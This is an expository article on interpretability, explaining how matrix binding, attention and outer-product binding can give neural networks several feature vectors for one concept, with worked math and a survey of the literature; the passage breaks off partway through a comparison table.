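# Feature multiplicity in neural networks: how combining features produces many vectors for one concept

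## Features as directions, and what a plain sum of them cannot express

Feature multiplicity is the presence of several distinct vectors for one concept inside a neural network. The term comes from interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) introduced it in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* while asking how a network might represent relations, such as the order of two words or which animal is sitting on which. Their concern was partly practical, because researchers now extract long lists of vectors from language models and try to attach a meaning to each one. Such a list is easiest to use if every concept has a single entry, but some concepts may have dozens if networks combine concepts in certain ways.

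### Features as directions

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of n numbers, its activations, which form a vector in n-dimensional space. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back in. Attention layers also carry information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at a given word also holds information about earlier words.

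The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. If we rotate the whole space and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the network behaves exactly the same. Anyone looking for meaning in the stream therefore has to look for directions.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that there are such directions to find. A feature, in this context, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about poetry", and its feature vector is the direction in activation space that stands for it. Wattenberg and Viégas write an activation vector x as a weighted sum:

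x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each vᵢ is a vector of length one, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i in this input. Most aᵢ are usually zero, because any one piece of text is about very few things.

To find out how strongly feature j is present, take the inner product of x with vⱼ. Since vⱼ has length one, the result is

⟨x, vⱼ⟩ = aⱼ + (the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩)

If the feature vectors are all at right angles, the second term is zero and the reading is exact. If they are only nearly at right angles, the second term is a small error, called interference. Suppose a text has "French" at strength 2, "poetry" at 1 and "question" at 0.5, and the inner product of any two different feature vectors is at most 0.05 in absolute value. The reading for poetry is within 0.125 of the true value. A feature that is absent from the text may read as high as 0.175 instead of zero, which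 a network can filter out with a threshold.

Tolerating small errors makes room for more features. An n-dimensional space holds only n vectors that are exactly at right angles, but the number of nearly orthogonal vectors that fit grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. They trained very small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions, and found that the networks stored more features when each was active less often. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage,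 Hume and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) later quantified this trade-off in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They asked how many dimensions d suffice for m features if at most k are active at once and each must be readable by an inner product. They found that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and proved that d cannot be much smaller. Because d grows only logarithmically with m, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions. But d grows quadratically with k, whereas it would need to grow only about in proportion to k if the network could use an arbitrary decoding procedure. In their proof, the vector that represents a feature need not be the vector that reads it. Errors stay small because each reading vector is nearly orthogonal to the vectors that represent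 the other features.

Researchers still dispute how far the hypothesis holds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several language models represent as points on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and the survey recommends stating the claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. Whether the claim holds can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, a linear readout for "black" against "white" pieces was right only 62–75% of the time, while a readout for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further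 and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ over which representations count as the same. The weak version is enough to raise the question of multiplicity, because if some features have their own vectors, we can ask whether any of them has several.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature catalogues

Researchers have to infer the vectors vᵢ from the activations. They usually do this by dictionary learning, which finds a set of vectors such that each activation is a weighted sum of only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and, a month later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models using a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first.

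A sparse autoencoder has two halves. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of non-negative numbers

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

where Wₑ is a matrix, b_d and bₑ are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

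x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary. Column i is the vector the autoencoder has learned for latent i, and the formula for x̂ has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis.

Training adjusts both halves to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a constant times the sum of the entries of f (the L1 penalty). The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second weakly favours using few latents. Without some pressure to use few latents, infinitely many sums would fit each activation equally well, because there are more latents than dimensions.

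The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent toward zero, including those that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced it with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the loss is just reconstruction error. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses plain TopK to study reasoning in language models. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can have more than k and a simple one fewer.

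All these losses measure only how well a few vectors add up to the activation, not what the vectors mean or how the network later uses the activation. A latent may therefore match one of the network's features, a blend of several, or part of one, and the researcher has to find out which afterwards.

Researchers hope that a feature catalogue will let them read a network's internal state as a short list of labelled entries, and change its behaviour by turning an entry up or down. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer whose middle layer has 512 neurons, recorded 8 billion activation vectors, and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. For each latent, they published a page showing the text that activates it most and the next tokens it makes more likely. A reader who finds that a latent fires on Arabic script and makes more Arabic script likely will label it "Arabic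 script".

### What a plain sum leaves out

Suppose the catalogue is perfect, with one correct vector for every concept. It still describes each activation as a set of concepts with strengths attached, and a set has no internal arrangement. Wattenberg and Viégas's example is a scene with a duck and a capybara. A network could represent the scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, and the sum would resemble both. But addition does not depend on order. If the duck is perched on the capybara, the sum is

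v_duck + v_capybara + v_perched

and if the capybara is perched on the duck, the sum is the same. No later layer could tell the two scenes apart, since it would receive identical numbers.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised the general version of this difficulty in 1988. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, they argued that neural networks are intrinsically limited in their ability to express complex, directed relations. Among the many replies, one type proposes a mechanism for binding, which means combining two representations so that their pairing or order can still be recovered.

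One crude solution is to give every combination its own unit, which requires no binding mechanism. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared this with the alternatives in 1989, using coloured shapes as examples. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) retells these examples with modern networks in mind. What Thorpe called a local code has one neuron for each pair of a colour and a shape, so a red circle and a red square have different neurons. A semi-local code, which Olah calls compositional, has separate neurons for colours and for shapes, so a red circle activates both "red" and "circle".

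The compositional code uses far fewer neurons, twenty instead of a hundred for ten colours and ten shapes. It is also easier to understand, and whatever a network learns about red applies to every red thing. But it has the duck's problem when there are two objects. A red circle beside a blue square activates "red", "circle", "blue" and "square", and so does a blue circle beside a red square. In the local code, these two scenes activate different neurons.

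Local and compositional codes differ even when there is only one object. Olah notes that a later neuron reading a local code can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. A neuron reading a compositional code can't do this with a single weighted sum and threshold. The weights for "black" and "circle" would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would those for "white" and "triangle", so all four together would exceed twice the threshold. But the weights for "black" and "triangle" could add up to no more than the threshold, and neither could those for "white" and "circle", so the same four weights could not exceed twice the threshold. Giving particular combinations their own directions can therefore help when a network has to treat those combinations in particular ways.

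Thorpe's examples also include a dense code, in which four neurons suffice for all the coloured shapes because four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for these patterns. With m on-off neurons there are 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be no larger than m. If only one item occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2ᵐ items, but the code is no longer compositional and most colours and shapes can't be read off linearly. Real features fall between these two cases because they combine, but only a few at a time. The combinations that never occur leave patterns free for more features in superposition.

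A linear readout for "red" would work well on the local code by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and the other red shapes. Olah would still not say that the code has a "red" feature. A catalogue of the code's features would list red circle, red square and red triangle, but not red.

### Multiplicity, and two senses of "duplicate"

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that networks that do use a binding mechanism may also end up with several vectors for one concept. If a network marks the position of a concept by multiplying its vector v by a fixed matrix A, then v and Av both stand for that concept, and a dictionary-learning method may list them separately. If the network instead multiplies two vectors entry by entry, a concept may get a different vector for each partner. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments, which assume random feature vectors and independently drawn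 inputs, as "conjectural". They leave open whether trained networks behave this way and list experiments that might settle the question.

Evidence is hard to look for because the literature uses "duplicate" and related terms for two different things. Two vectors can be duplicates in meaning, when they stand for the same concept, or duplicates in direction, when the angle between them is small. The vectors v and Av are duplicates in meaning, but if A is a random rotation they are nearly orthogonal, so comparing angles would not pair them up. Comparing when they fire would not help either, because in the idealised case a concept's presence in one position is independent of its presence in the other.

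Bricken and colleagues reported duplicate directions when they mapped their dictionaries. Latents for related things, such as various kinds of Arabic text, lay in tight clusters with small angles between them. But small angles do not guarantee a shared meaning, or any meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose comments appear alongside the work, replicated it and found that more than half of the latents in his autoencoder almost never fired. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, though their decoder vectors differed, and 95% of them fired at once on one input. He could not work out what the shared direction meant.

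We can judge whether two latents mean the same thing by comparing the inputs they fire on or their effects on the output, and the two comparisons can give different results. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from two separately trained transformers and found a pair that both responded to an abbreviated journal name in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on next-token scores were negatively correlated. The difference was superficial in this case, because both latents strongly promoted the one token that mattered, a full stop, and the negative correlation came from tokens that were implausible anyway.

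Wattenberg and Viégas do not distinguish the two senses. They propose looking for "redundant or contextually dependent feature vectors" as a sign of multiplicity. Their example is Bricken and colleagues' catalogue, which has one latent for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. These latents are plausibly duplicates in meaning. If they also lie close together, they match v and Av poorly, since those should be nearly orthogonal, and some other process may have produced them.

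## Matrix binding: one copy of each feature for every position

The vectors v and Av arise from a simple method of storing two things in order. Take two vectors x and y, each a sum of feature vectors, and two fixed n-by-n matrices A and B. Matrix binding represents the ordered pair (x, y) by the single vector

r = Ax + By

which has n entries, just like x and y. For the duck and the capybara, let A mark the animal on top and B the animal underneath. A duck on a capybara is then Av_duck + Bv_capybara, and a capybara on a duck is Av_capybara + Bv_duck. The difference between these two vectors is

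(A − B)(v_duck − v_capybara)

so a later layer receives identical numbers for the two scenes only if A and B have the same effect on v_duck − v_capybara. Two random matrices practically never do. In a plain sum, A and B are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. A − B is then zero, and the order is lost.

### Reading each part back

A later layer also has to find out which animal is where. This is easiest to follow when A and B are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space without changing any length. For such a matrix AᵀA = I, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and I is the identity, so

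⟨Avᵢ, Avⱼ⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, AᵀAvⱼ⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

Multiplying by A therefore leaves the angles between the feature vectors unchanged. If we compare a vector multiplied by A with one multiplied by B, we get

⟨Avᵢ, Bvⱼ⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, AᵀBvⱼ⟩

If A and B are independent random orthogonal matrices, AᵀB is also a random orthogonal matrix, so it maps vⱼ to a random direction. The inner product of a fixed unit vector with a random one is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. This holds even when i and j are the same, so the two copies of the duck vector, Av_duck and Bv_duck, are no closer to each other than to a copy of "poetry".

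To measure how strongly feature i is present in x, take the inner product of r with Avᵢ:

⟨r, Avᵢ⟩ = ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ + ⟨By, Avᵢ⟩

The term ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ is the reading that x alone would give, and the rest is interference from y. Suppose x and y have 1,000 dimensions and each contain ten random feature vectors at strength 1. The reading for a feature in x then has a typical error of about 0.14, compared with 0.09 if r held only x. Using Bvᵢ instead of Avᵢ gives the reading for y.

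### Earlier versions of the method

The formula predates its use in interpretability. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, looked for a way to compute a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words. They started with an arbitrary function of two word vectors u and v, assumed that it was linear and that its result lay in the same space as u and v, and arrived at p = Au + Bv. In their tests, models that multiplied word vectors matched human judgments of sentence similarity better than models that added them. Zanzotto, Korkontzelos and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Linear Models for Compositional Distributional Semantics*, proposed a way to estimate the parameters of linear models of this form.

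In *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, Gallant and Okaywe (2013) were partly motivated by neuroscience to study matrix binding. The brain has many recurrent connections, which a matrix can describe, and they asked whether such connections could bind things together even if random. They filled a matrix with random entries of +1 and −1 and showed that after this matrix multiplies a sum of vectors, an inner product can still detect which vectors are in the sum.

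They also estimated that 899 dimensions are enough to tell the 20 random vectors in a sum from 1,000 others without a single mistake at least 98% of the time. Telling 100 from 100,000 others takes about 6,900. The number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of vectors in the sum and, as in the result of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, only logarithmically with the number of others. Matrix binding doubles both numbers of vectors, so most of the extra dimensions it needs come from having twice as many vectors active at once.

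Multiplying by a matrix of random +1s and −1s makes a typical vector in 1,000 dimensions about 32 times longer, and multiplying twice makes it about 1,000 times longer. When a representation needs several multiplications, the parts multiplied most often can therefore dominate the sum. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Gallant, 2022) solves this by using random orthogonal matrices, which preserve a vector's length however many times we multiply. They are also easy to undo, because the inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose. Multiplying r by Aᵀ gives x + AᵀBy, and we can then read x directly with the ordinary vectors vᵢ.

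### From m features to 2m

Wattenberg and Viégas asked what a dictionary learner, such as a sparse autoencoder, would find if a network stored its information this way. Their idealised case has m random feature vectors, v₁ to vₘ, which combine to give x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, where each aᵢ is independently 1 with probability 1/m and otherwise 0. Given enough samples of x, a good dictionary learner recovers the feature vectors.

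Now let the network store pairs as z = x + Ay. This is matrix binding with the identity in place of one of the two matrices. Draw y independently from the same distribution as x, and write bᵢ for the strengths of its features. Because multiplication by A distributes over a sum,

z = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ + b₁Av₁ + … + bₘAvₘ

If A is random, the vectors Avᵢ are nearly orthogonal to the vᵢ. So z, like x, is a sparse sum of nearly orthogonal vectors with independent strengths, but with 2m vectors instead of m. A learner that could recover the m vectors from x will probably return all 2m from z. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

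With m = 1,000, the learner returns 2,000 vectors for 1,000 concepts. On average, each z contains two of these vectors. In a million samples, v₁₇ and Av₁₇ each appear about 1,000 times, and they appear together about once. v₁₇ appears just as often with Av₈₀₃, which represents an unrelated concept. Nothing in the samples indicates that v₁₇ and Av₁₇ represent the same concept.

A learner that gave each concept only one vector would make large errors. The best compromise between v₁₇ and Av₁₇ lies halfway between them, at 45 degrees to both. When only v₁₇ is present, the closest multiple of this compromise misses half of v₁₇'s squared length. A learner with room for 2,000 latents can avoid this error by using both vectors for every concept. With room for only 1,000, it would have to leave some out. It might keep v₁₇ for one concept and Av₈₀₃ for another, and its catalogue would look free of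 duplicates only because half the vectors were missing.

The derivation depends on x and y being independent. If y is the previous word in a text, it usually shares its topic with the current word, so v_poetry and Av_poetry would nearly always appear together. One latent with the vector v_poetry + Av_poetry could then replace the two separate latents, and limiting the number of active latents in an autoencoder favors this replacement. The derivation therefore applies better to features that change from word to word, such as parts of speech, than to features that persist through a paragraph.

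### Longer lists and trees

For a list of length L, use L different matrices:

r = A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + … + A_L y_L

By the same argument, every concept has L vectors, one for each position. A list of five words with 1,000 features per word therefore has 5,000 feature vectors. The matrices can also be powers of a single matrix M, so they don't all have to be learned separately. Gallant encodes the sequence a, b, c as Ma + M²b + M³c.

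Wattenberg and Viégas describe each matrix as defining a slot that a network can write to and later read from. A rotation can carry the contents of a slot into any part of the space, so the slots overlap completely rather than occupying a separate block of dimensions for each item in the list. Their contents stay distinct only because the individual vectors are nearly orthogonal.

Two matrices are enough to encode every position in a binary tree. Each parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the vectors of its left and right children. If the path from the top to a leaf goes left, right, left, a feature v at that leaf contributes M₁M₂M₁v to the top vector. A full tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, so v has eight possible copies, and 1,000 features have 8,000. If leaves can also occur at depths 1 and 2, there are six more positions.

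This works only because the order of multiplication matters. If M₁M₂ equalled M₂M₁, a leaf's vector for a given feature would depend only on how many left and right turns lead to it, and the eight leaves would have only four distinct vectors per feature. Wattenberg and Viégas wrote that they had not found this tree mechanism explicitly in the literature, although Gallant and Okaywe had suggested the same rule for binary parse trees. The mechanism also resembles recursive neural networks, which compute a sentence's vector by working up its parse tree.

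### Attention as approximate matrix binding

Transformers contain a component that does something very similar. In the account of Elhage and colleagues, an attention layer consists of several heads that work independently, and each adds its result to the residual stream. If tⱼ is the vector of token j, a head adds to the stream of token i the quantity

the sum, over tokens j, of αᵢⱼW_O W_V tⱼ

The matrix W_V compresses tⱼ to a short list of numbers, often 64 or 128. The weight αᵢⱼ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token j, and W_O expands the result to the full size of the stream. The weights αᵢⱼ depend on the text, whereas W_O and W_V stay fixed after training. For a head that always attends to the previous token alone, the new vector of token i is

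tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁, with A = W_O W_V

which is the formula z = x + Ay. If the earlier layers represent "this word is an insult" by the vector v, the stream after this head can contain Av at the word that follows an insult.

A head that attends from each verb to its subject marks the subject with its matrix, wherever the subject is in the sentence. If a head divides its attention between two tokens, it multiplies both by the same matrix and adds the results, so that head's output doesn't record their order. If two heads with matrices A and C both attend fully to the previous token, they add (A + C)v to the stream, and a dictionary learner would learn one new vector rather than two. The number of copies therefore depends on which heads attend to the same tokens, as well as on how many heads there are. A head in a later layer can move a copy to a third token, which multiplies it by another matrix, as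 in the tree.

Wattenberg and Viégas caution that attention does not exactly match matrix binding. One difference is nonlinearity. A transformer normalises the length of the stream's vector before each layer reads it, so the strength of a copy depends on everything else in the stream. Normalisation alone would not change the direction of Av. The activation functions between attention layers are more disruptive, because they can turn a mixture of features into something that is no longer a sum of the original copies.

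Low rank probably changes the count more. Suppose the stream has 1,024 dimensions and a head works with 64. Its matrix A = W_O W_V can read at most 64 independent directions, and it maps any feature vector at right angles to all of them to zero. If the head keeps a random 64-dimensional part of each vector and deletes the rest, a typical feature vector of length one keeps one sixteenth of its squared length, so its copy has length ¼. The copies also all lie in the same 64 dimensions, so even after rescaling to length one, two of them typically have an inner product of about 0.13, compared with 0.03 for random directions in the whole stream.

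Training can do better than a random choice by aligning the 64 dimensions with the features that later layers need. Wattenberg and Viégas note that features can still be read back if their copies keep a length close to one. The others leave faint copies or none, and a dictionary learner may not assign a latent to a faint copy, since omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error. If the head in the example with 1,000 features carried 50 of them at full strength, a dictionary learner would find about 1,050 vectors instead of 2,000. When the matrix has low rank, the learner should therefore find several vectors for some concepts and only one for many others.

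The matrices of a trained network may also be close to the identity or to each other. If A is close to the identity, Av points in nearly the same direction as v, and a dictionary learner will list the two as one. If two heads have nearly the same matrix, their copies coincide. But the network then also has trouble telling the positions apart, because the near-orthogonality that produces separate dictionary entries also keeps the slots readable. A network that marks position by strength can distinguish positions without separate directions. Mitchell and Lapata considered this simpler rule, αu + βv, and gave the example of 0.4 times the vector for "horse" plus 0.6 times the vector for "run". Swapping the words changes the sum, but each word keeps a single direction.

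### Induction features

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a large family of latents that one such matrix seems to have produced. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained autoencoders on the outputs of an attention layer's heads, before W_O expands them. In a small two-layer transformer, they found a latent that fires on the second "black" in a text such as "blackboard … black" and makes "board" more likely as the next token. Predicting that a pair of tokens will repeat is known as induction.

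Kissane and colleagues found that a single head accounted for 94% of the variance in the latent's activation. Most of that head's contribution came from earlier "board" tokens, and when the latent fired strongly, more than 99.9% did. The latent did not fire on "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model also predicts "board" but the text has no earlier "board" to copy. So the latent stands for "board comes next, because this pair has occurred before".

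They then looked for similar latents and found 586, about 5% of all the latents that ever fired, in which the same head was responsible for at least 60% of the decoder weight. For each, they took the token it promotes most and checked whether the latent fires when a pair ending in that token recurs, but not when the pair first occurs. This held in more than 60% of cases for 450 of the 586, compared with 3 of 500 latents in which the head contributed little of the decoder weight. They called this a crude proof of concept that probably has many false positives and negatives.

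Wattenberg and Viégas cite these latents as a sign that multiplicity could easily occur. The latents partly support this idea, because the head multiplies everything it copies by the same matrix. A latent activated almost entirely by earlier "board" tokens should therefore have a vector close to the original "board" vector multiplied by that matrix. Several hundred other tokens have a similar latent. But the autoencoder was trained only on the attention layer's output, where the original token vectors do not appear, so it could not have found both the original vector and the transformed one for any token. A direct test would take the original vectors from the residual stream and check whether one matrix maps each of them to the vector of its induction latent.

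The autoencoder had about 16,000 latents, too few for this family to have one for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Kissane and colleagues point out that if many families need one latent per token, autoencoders for larger models may have to be extremely wide. Other latents in their catalogue depend on several heads at once. One, for example, fires inside questions beginning with "Which", and no single head's matrix would account for its vector.

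A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers and notes by Anthropic, reports an attempt to describe the copying operation itself. The researchers trained a wide attention layer with many heads to imitate an attention layer of the original model. They pushed each head of the new layer towards low-rank matrices and treated it as one feature. An entry in the catalogue then describes which tokens a head connects and what it moves between them, so one entry could cover all the copies that the head makes. They reported some progress, including heads that they could interpret.

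### Are the copies an error?

Wattenberg and Viégas describe multiplicity as a kind of false positive. Someone might object that the vectors stand for different facts. "This token is toxic" and "the previous token was toxic" can be true or false independently, and a network may need to treat them differently. If a feature is a property of the input, these are two features, and a dictionary should list both. Merging them would make the dictionary worse, because a toxic word and the harmless word after it would get the same label.

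The objection is correct about the individual entries, but the dictionary leaves out a relation between them. Mitchell and Lapata described this problem before such dictionaries existed. A simple network may represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" identically, as a plain sum does. Or it may give John as subject and John as object unrelated representations, and so fail to capture that both sentences involve the same people. Matrix binding gives the two sentences different representations. Anyone who knows the matrices can also connect the two vectors for John, because multiplying the John-as-subject vector by the right matrix gives the John-as-object vector. A reader who has only the list of vectors still can't tell that they are related in this way.

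For m = 1,000, this reader sees 2,000 correct entries but no sign that they form 1,000 pairs. Someone who reads the texts on which two latents fire may guess that both relate to toxicity. Knowing A would confirm the guess and reveal the other 999 pairs, but someone has to find A first, either from the network's weights or from the catalogue. Without A, a researcher who wants to suppress toxicity may adjust one vector and overlook the other.

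How much the missing relation matters depends on what the two entries represent. Many readers would want to treat "toxic" here and "toxic" one word earlier as one concept with two positions. The induction latents are a harder case. "This token is board" describes the text so far, while "board comes next" is a prediction, so a catalogue should keep them separate even though both concern the same word and a single head computes one from the other.

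## Outer-product binding: from m features to m squared

In matrix binding each position has one fixed matrix, so a concept's vector depends only on where the concept is. Outer-product binding multiplies the two parts of a pair by each other, which makes a concept's vector depend on its partner as well. Take two vectors x and y with n entries each, and multiply every entry of x by every entry of y. The products fill an n-by-n table, the outer product of x and y:

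r = xyᵀ

The entry of r in row i and column j is xᵢyⱼ. With x = (1, 0, 3) and y = (2, 1, −1), the rows of r are (2, 1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 3, −3). Swapping x and y turns the rows into columns, so r depends on their order.

If we know y, we can recover x by multiplying the table by y:

ry = xyᵀy = ‖y‖²x

In the example, ry = (6, 0, 18) and ‖y‖² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so dividing ry by ‖y‖² gives back x = (1, 0, 3). Multiplying the transposed table by x and dividing by ‖x‖² recovers y.

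### Roles and fillers

Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, proposed outer products as a general method for representing structures in neural networks. The longer treatment, Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. It breaks a structure into roles, which are positions, and fillers, which occupy them. The string "aba" has the letter a in the first role, b in the second and a again in the third. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the vectors of the three letters and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the vectors of the three roles, the string becomes

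S = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + f₃r₃ᵀ

A sum of outer products, one for each filler-role pair, is called a tensor product representation (TPR). The term "tensor" includes tables with more than two axes, which nested structures require.

To find out which letter comes first, multiply S by r₁:

Sr₁ = ‖r₁‖²f₁ + ⟨r₂, r₁⟩f₂ + ⟨r₃, r₁⟩f₃

If the role vectors are at right angles to each other, only the first term remains and the answer is exact up to a scale factor. Smolensky shows that the answer can still be exact if the role vectors are only linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector whose inner product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. Multiplying S by this unbinding vector returns the filler alone.

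At most n role vectors can be linearly independent in n dimensions. A network that uses more roles, or that reads with the role vectors themselves, will have interference. For random role vectors in 1,000 dimensions, Smolensky's formula gives each wrong filler an average contribution of about 2.5% of the right filler's, so it would take about 40 bindings before the wrong contributions could add up to the size of the right one. He calls this estimate very conservative because it adds absolute values, whereas the actual errors have both signs and partly cancel.

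The drawback is that each binding multiplies the size of the representation. Two vectors of 1,000 entries make a table of a million entries, and binding that table to another role vector of the same length makes a billion.

### Back to n dimensions

A layer with n activations can't hold n² numbers. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore call the plain outer product "a cheat" and describe much of the later literature as ways around this problem. The usual way is to apply a projection π, which maps the table's n² entries to n weighted sums of them. The representation of a pair is then r = π(xyᵀ).

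The best-known projection is circular convolution. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, used it so that a bound pair would have the same size as its parts and could become part of something larger. Circular convolution adds the table's entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. If we number the rows and columns of the example from 0, the first output is the sum of the entries whose row and column numbers add up to 0 or 3, which are 2, 0 and 3. The second output sums the entries whose row and column numbers add up to 1 or 4, and the third sums those whose numbers add up to 2. The result is t = (5, −2, 5).

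To recover x from t, Plate uses circular correlation, whose output at position j is

y₀tⱼ + y₁tⱼ₊₁ + y₂tⱼ₊₂

with positions again wrapping around. This gives (3, −4, 17), and dividing by ‖y‖² = 6 gives about (0.5, −0.67, 2.83). The original was (1, 0, 3). Three numbers can't preserve everything in a table of nine, so what comes back is a distorted copy. Plate's method compares this copy with a stored list of known vectors and picks the closest. The entries of the vectors have to be random, with an average of zero, and the variance of the noise falls in proportion to 1/n. Plate's example of a comfortable load is three pairs drawn from 1,024 possible items, in a vector of 512 entries. Recognising those items takes only about 60 bits of information, which is why poor copies are good enough.

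Circular convolution gives the same answer for (x, y) and (y, x), so the duck on the capybara and the capybara on the duck would get the same vector. A network can avoid this by shuffling the entries of one vector in a fixed way before binding, or by binding each animal to a vector for its role. An even simpler projection, which also ignores order, keeps only the main diagonal of the table. This is the entry-by-entry product of x and y, which in the example is (2, 0, −3).

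When a vector holds several pairs, retrieving one partner also returns noise from the others. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) writes the result as the right filler plus pseudo-random noise, and describes this family of methods as trading the exactness of a TPR for a fixed size. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, asked which projection loses least. They allowed output k to be any weighted sum of the products xᵢyⱼ and measured the mean squared error in recovering x, on a scale where guessing zero gives an error of 1. For a single pair, circular convolution had an error of about 0.5, and the best projection found by their numerical search had an error of 0.2. That projection has the structure of the octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. With many pairs in one vector,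 the advantage disappeared, and a random projection did as well as either method. A trained network would therefore not need to discover any particular algebra to bind this way.

A counterpart for vectors of zeros and ones uses exclusive-or (⊕), which outputs 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Wattenberg and Viégas describe r = x ⊕ P(y), where P shuffles the entries of y so that the order of x and y matters. If x is 1100 and P(y) is 1010, then r is 0110, and r ⊕ P(y) returns 1100. The method is elegant but needs extremely long vectors to store and decode much information.

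### Expanding the product

Now let x and y each be a sum of features, as in the linear representation hypothesis, with x = a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ and y = b₁v₁ + … + bₘvₘ. Multiplying out the outer product gives one term for every feature of x combined with every feature of y. Since π only takes weighted sums, it acts on each term separately:

r = the sum, over all i and j, of aᵢbⱼπ(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

This is again a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but there are now m² of them, one for each ordered pair of features, and each vector's weight is the product of the two features' strengths. If the projection ignores order, the pairs (i, j) and (j, i) share a vector, which leaves m(m + 1)/2 vectors.

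Each of these vectors represents a pair of features. The duck comes first in m of them, including π(v_duck v_capybaraᵀ) and π(v_duck v_heronᵀ), and second in m. If the original feature vectors are random, the pair vectors are nearly orthogonal under a suitable projection, even when they share a concept.

A single latent that covers the duck with all its partners would be of little use in a learned dictionary. Suppose there are 1,000 features and y contains any ten of them at strength 1. The obvious vector for such a latent replaces y with its average over all samples, which is 0.01 times the sum of all the feature vectors. This average has a squared length of about 0.1, compared with about 10 for a typical y, so the latent would capture only about 1% of the squared length that the duck contributes to r. But if one partner is nearly always present, the duck's vector with that partner appears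 almost whenever the duck does, and a latent for it could be mistaken for a general "duck" latent.

Wattenberg and Viégas call the m² vectors "potential" feature vectors because a pair's vector appears in the activations only if feature i occurs in x while feature j occurs in y. A learner can't discover a vector whose strength is zero in every sample. If each of 1,000 features occurs with only 20 partners, the data contain 20,000 pairs instead of a million. A feature that always has the same partner has just one vector, and the activations can't be used to distinguish the feature from the pair. So m² is an upper limit, and the actual number depends on which combinations the training text contains.

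### The cost for 1,000 features

Suppose m = 1,000 and exactly ten features are active in x and ten in y, chosen independently at random. Matrix binding produces 2m = 2,000 vectors, of which 20 are active. Outer-product binding produces 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 candidates, of which 10 × 10 = 100 are active.

| | Matrix binding | Outer-product binding |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vectors, M | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
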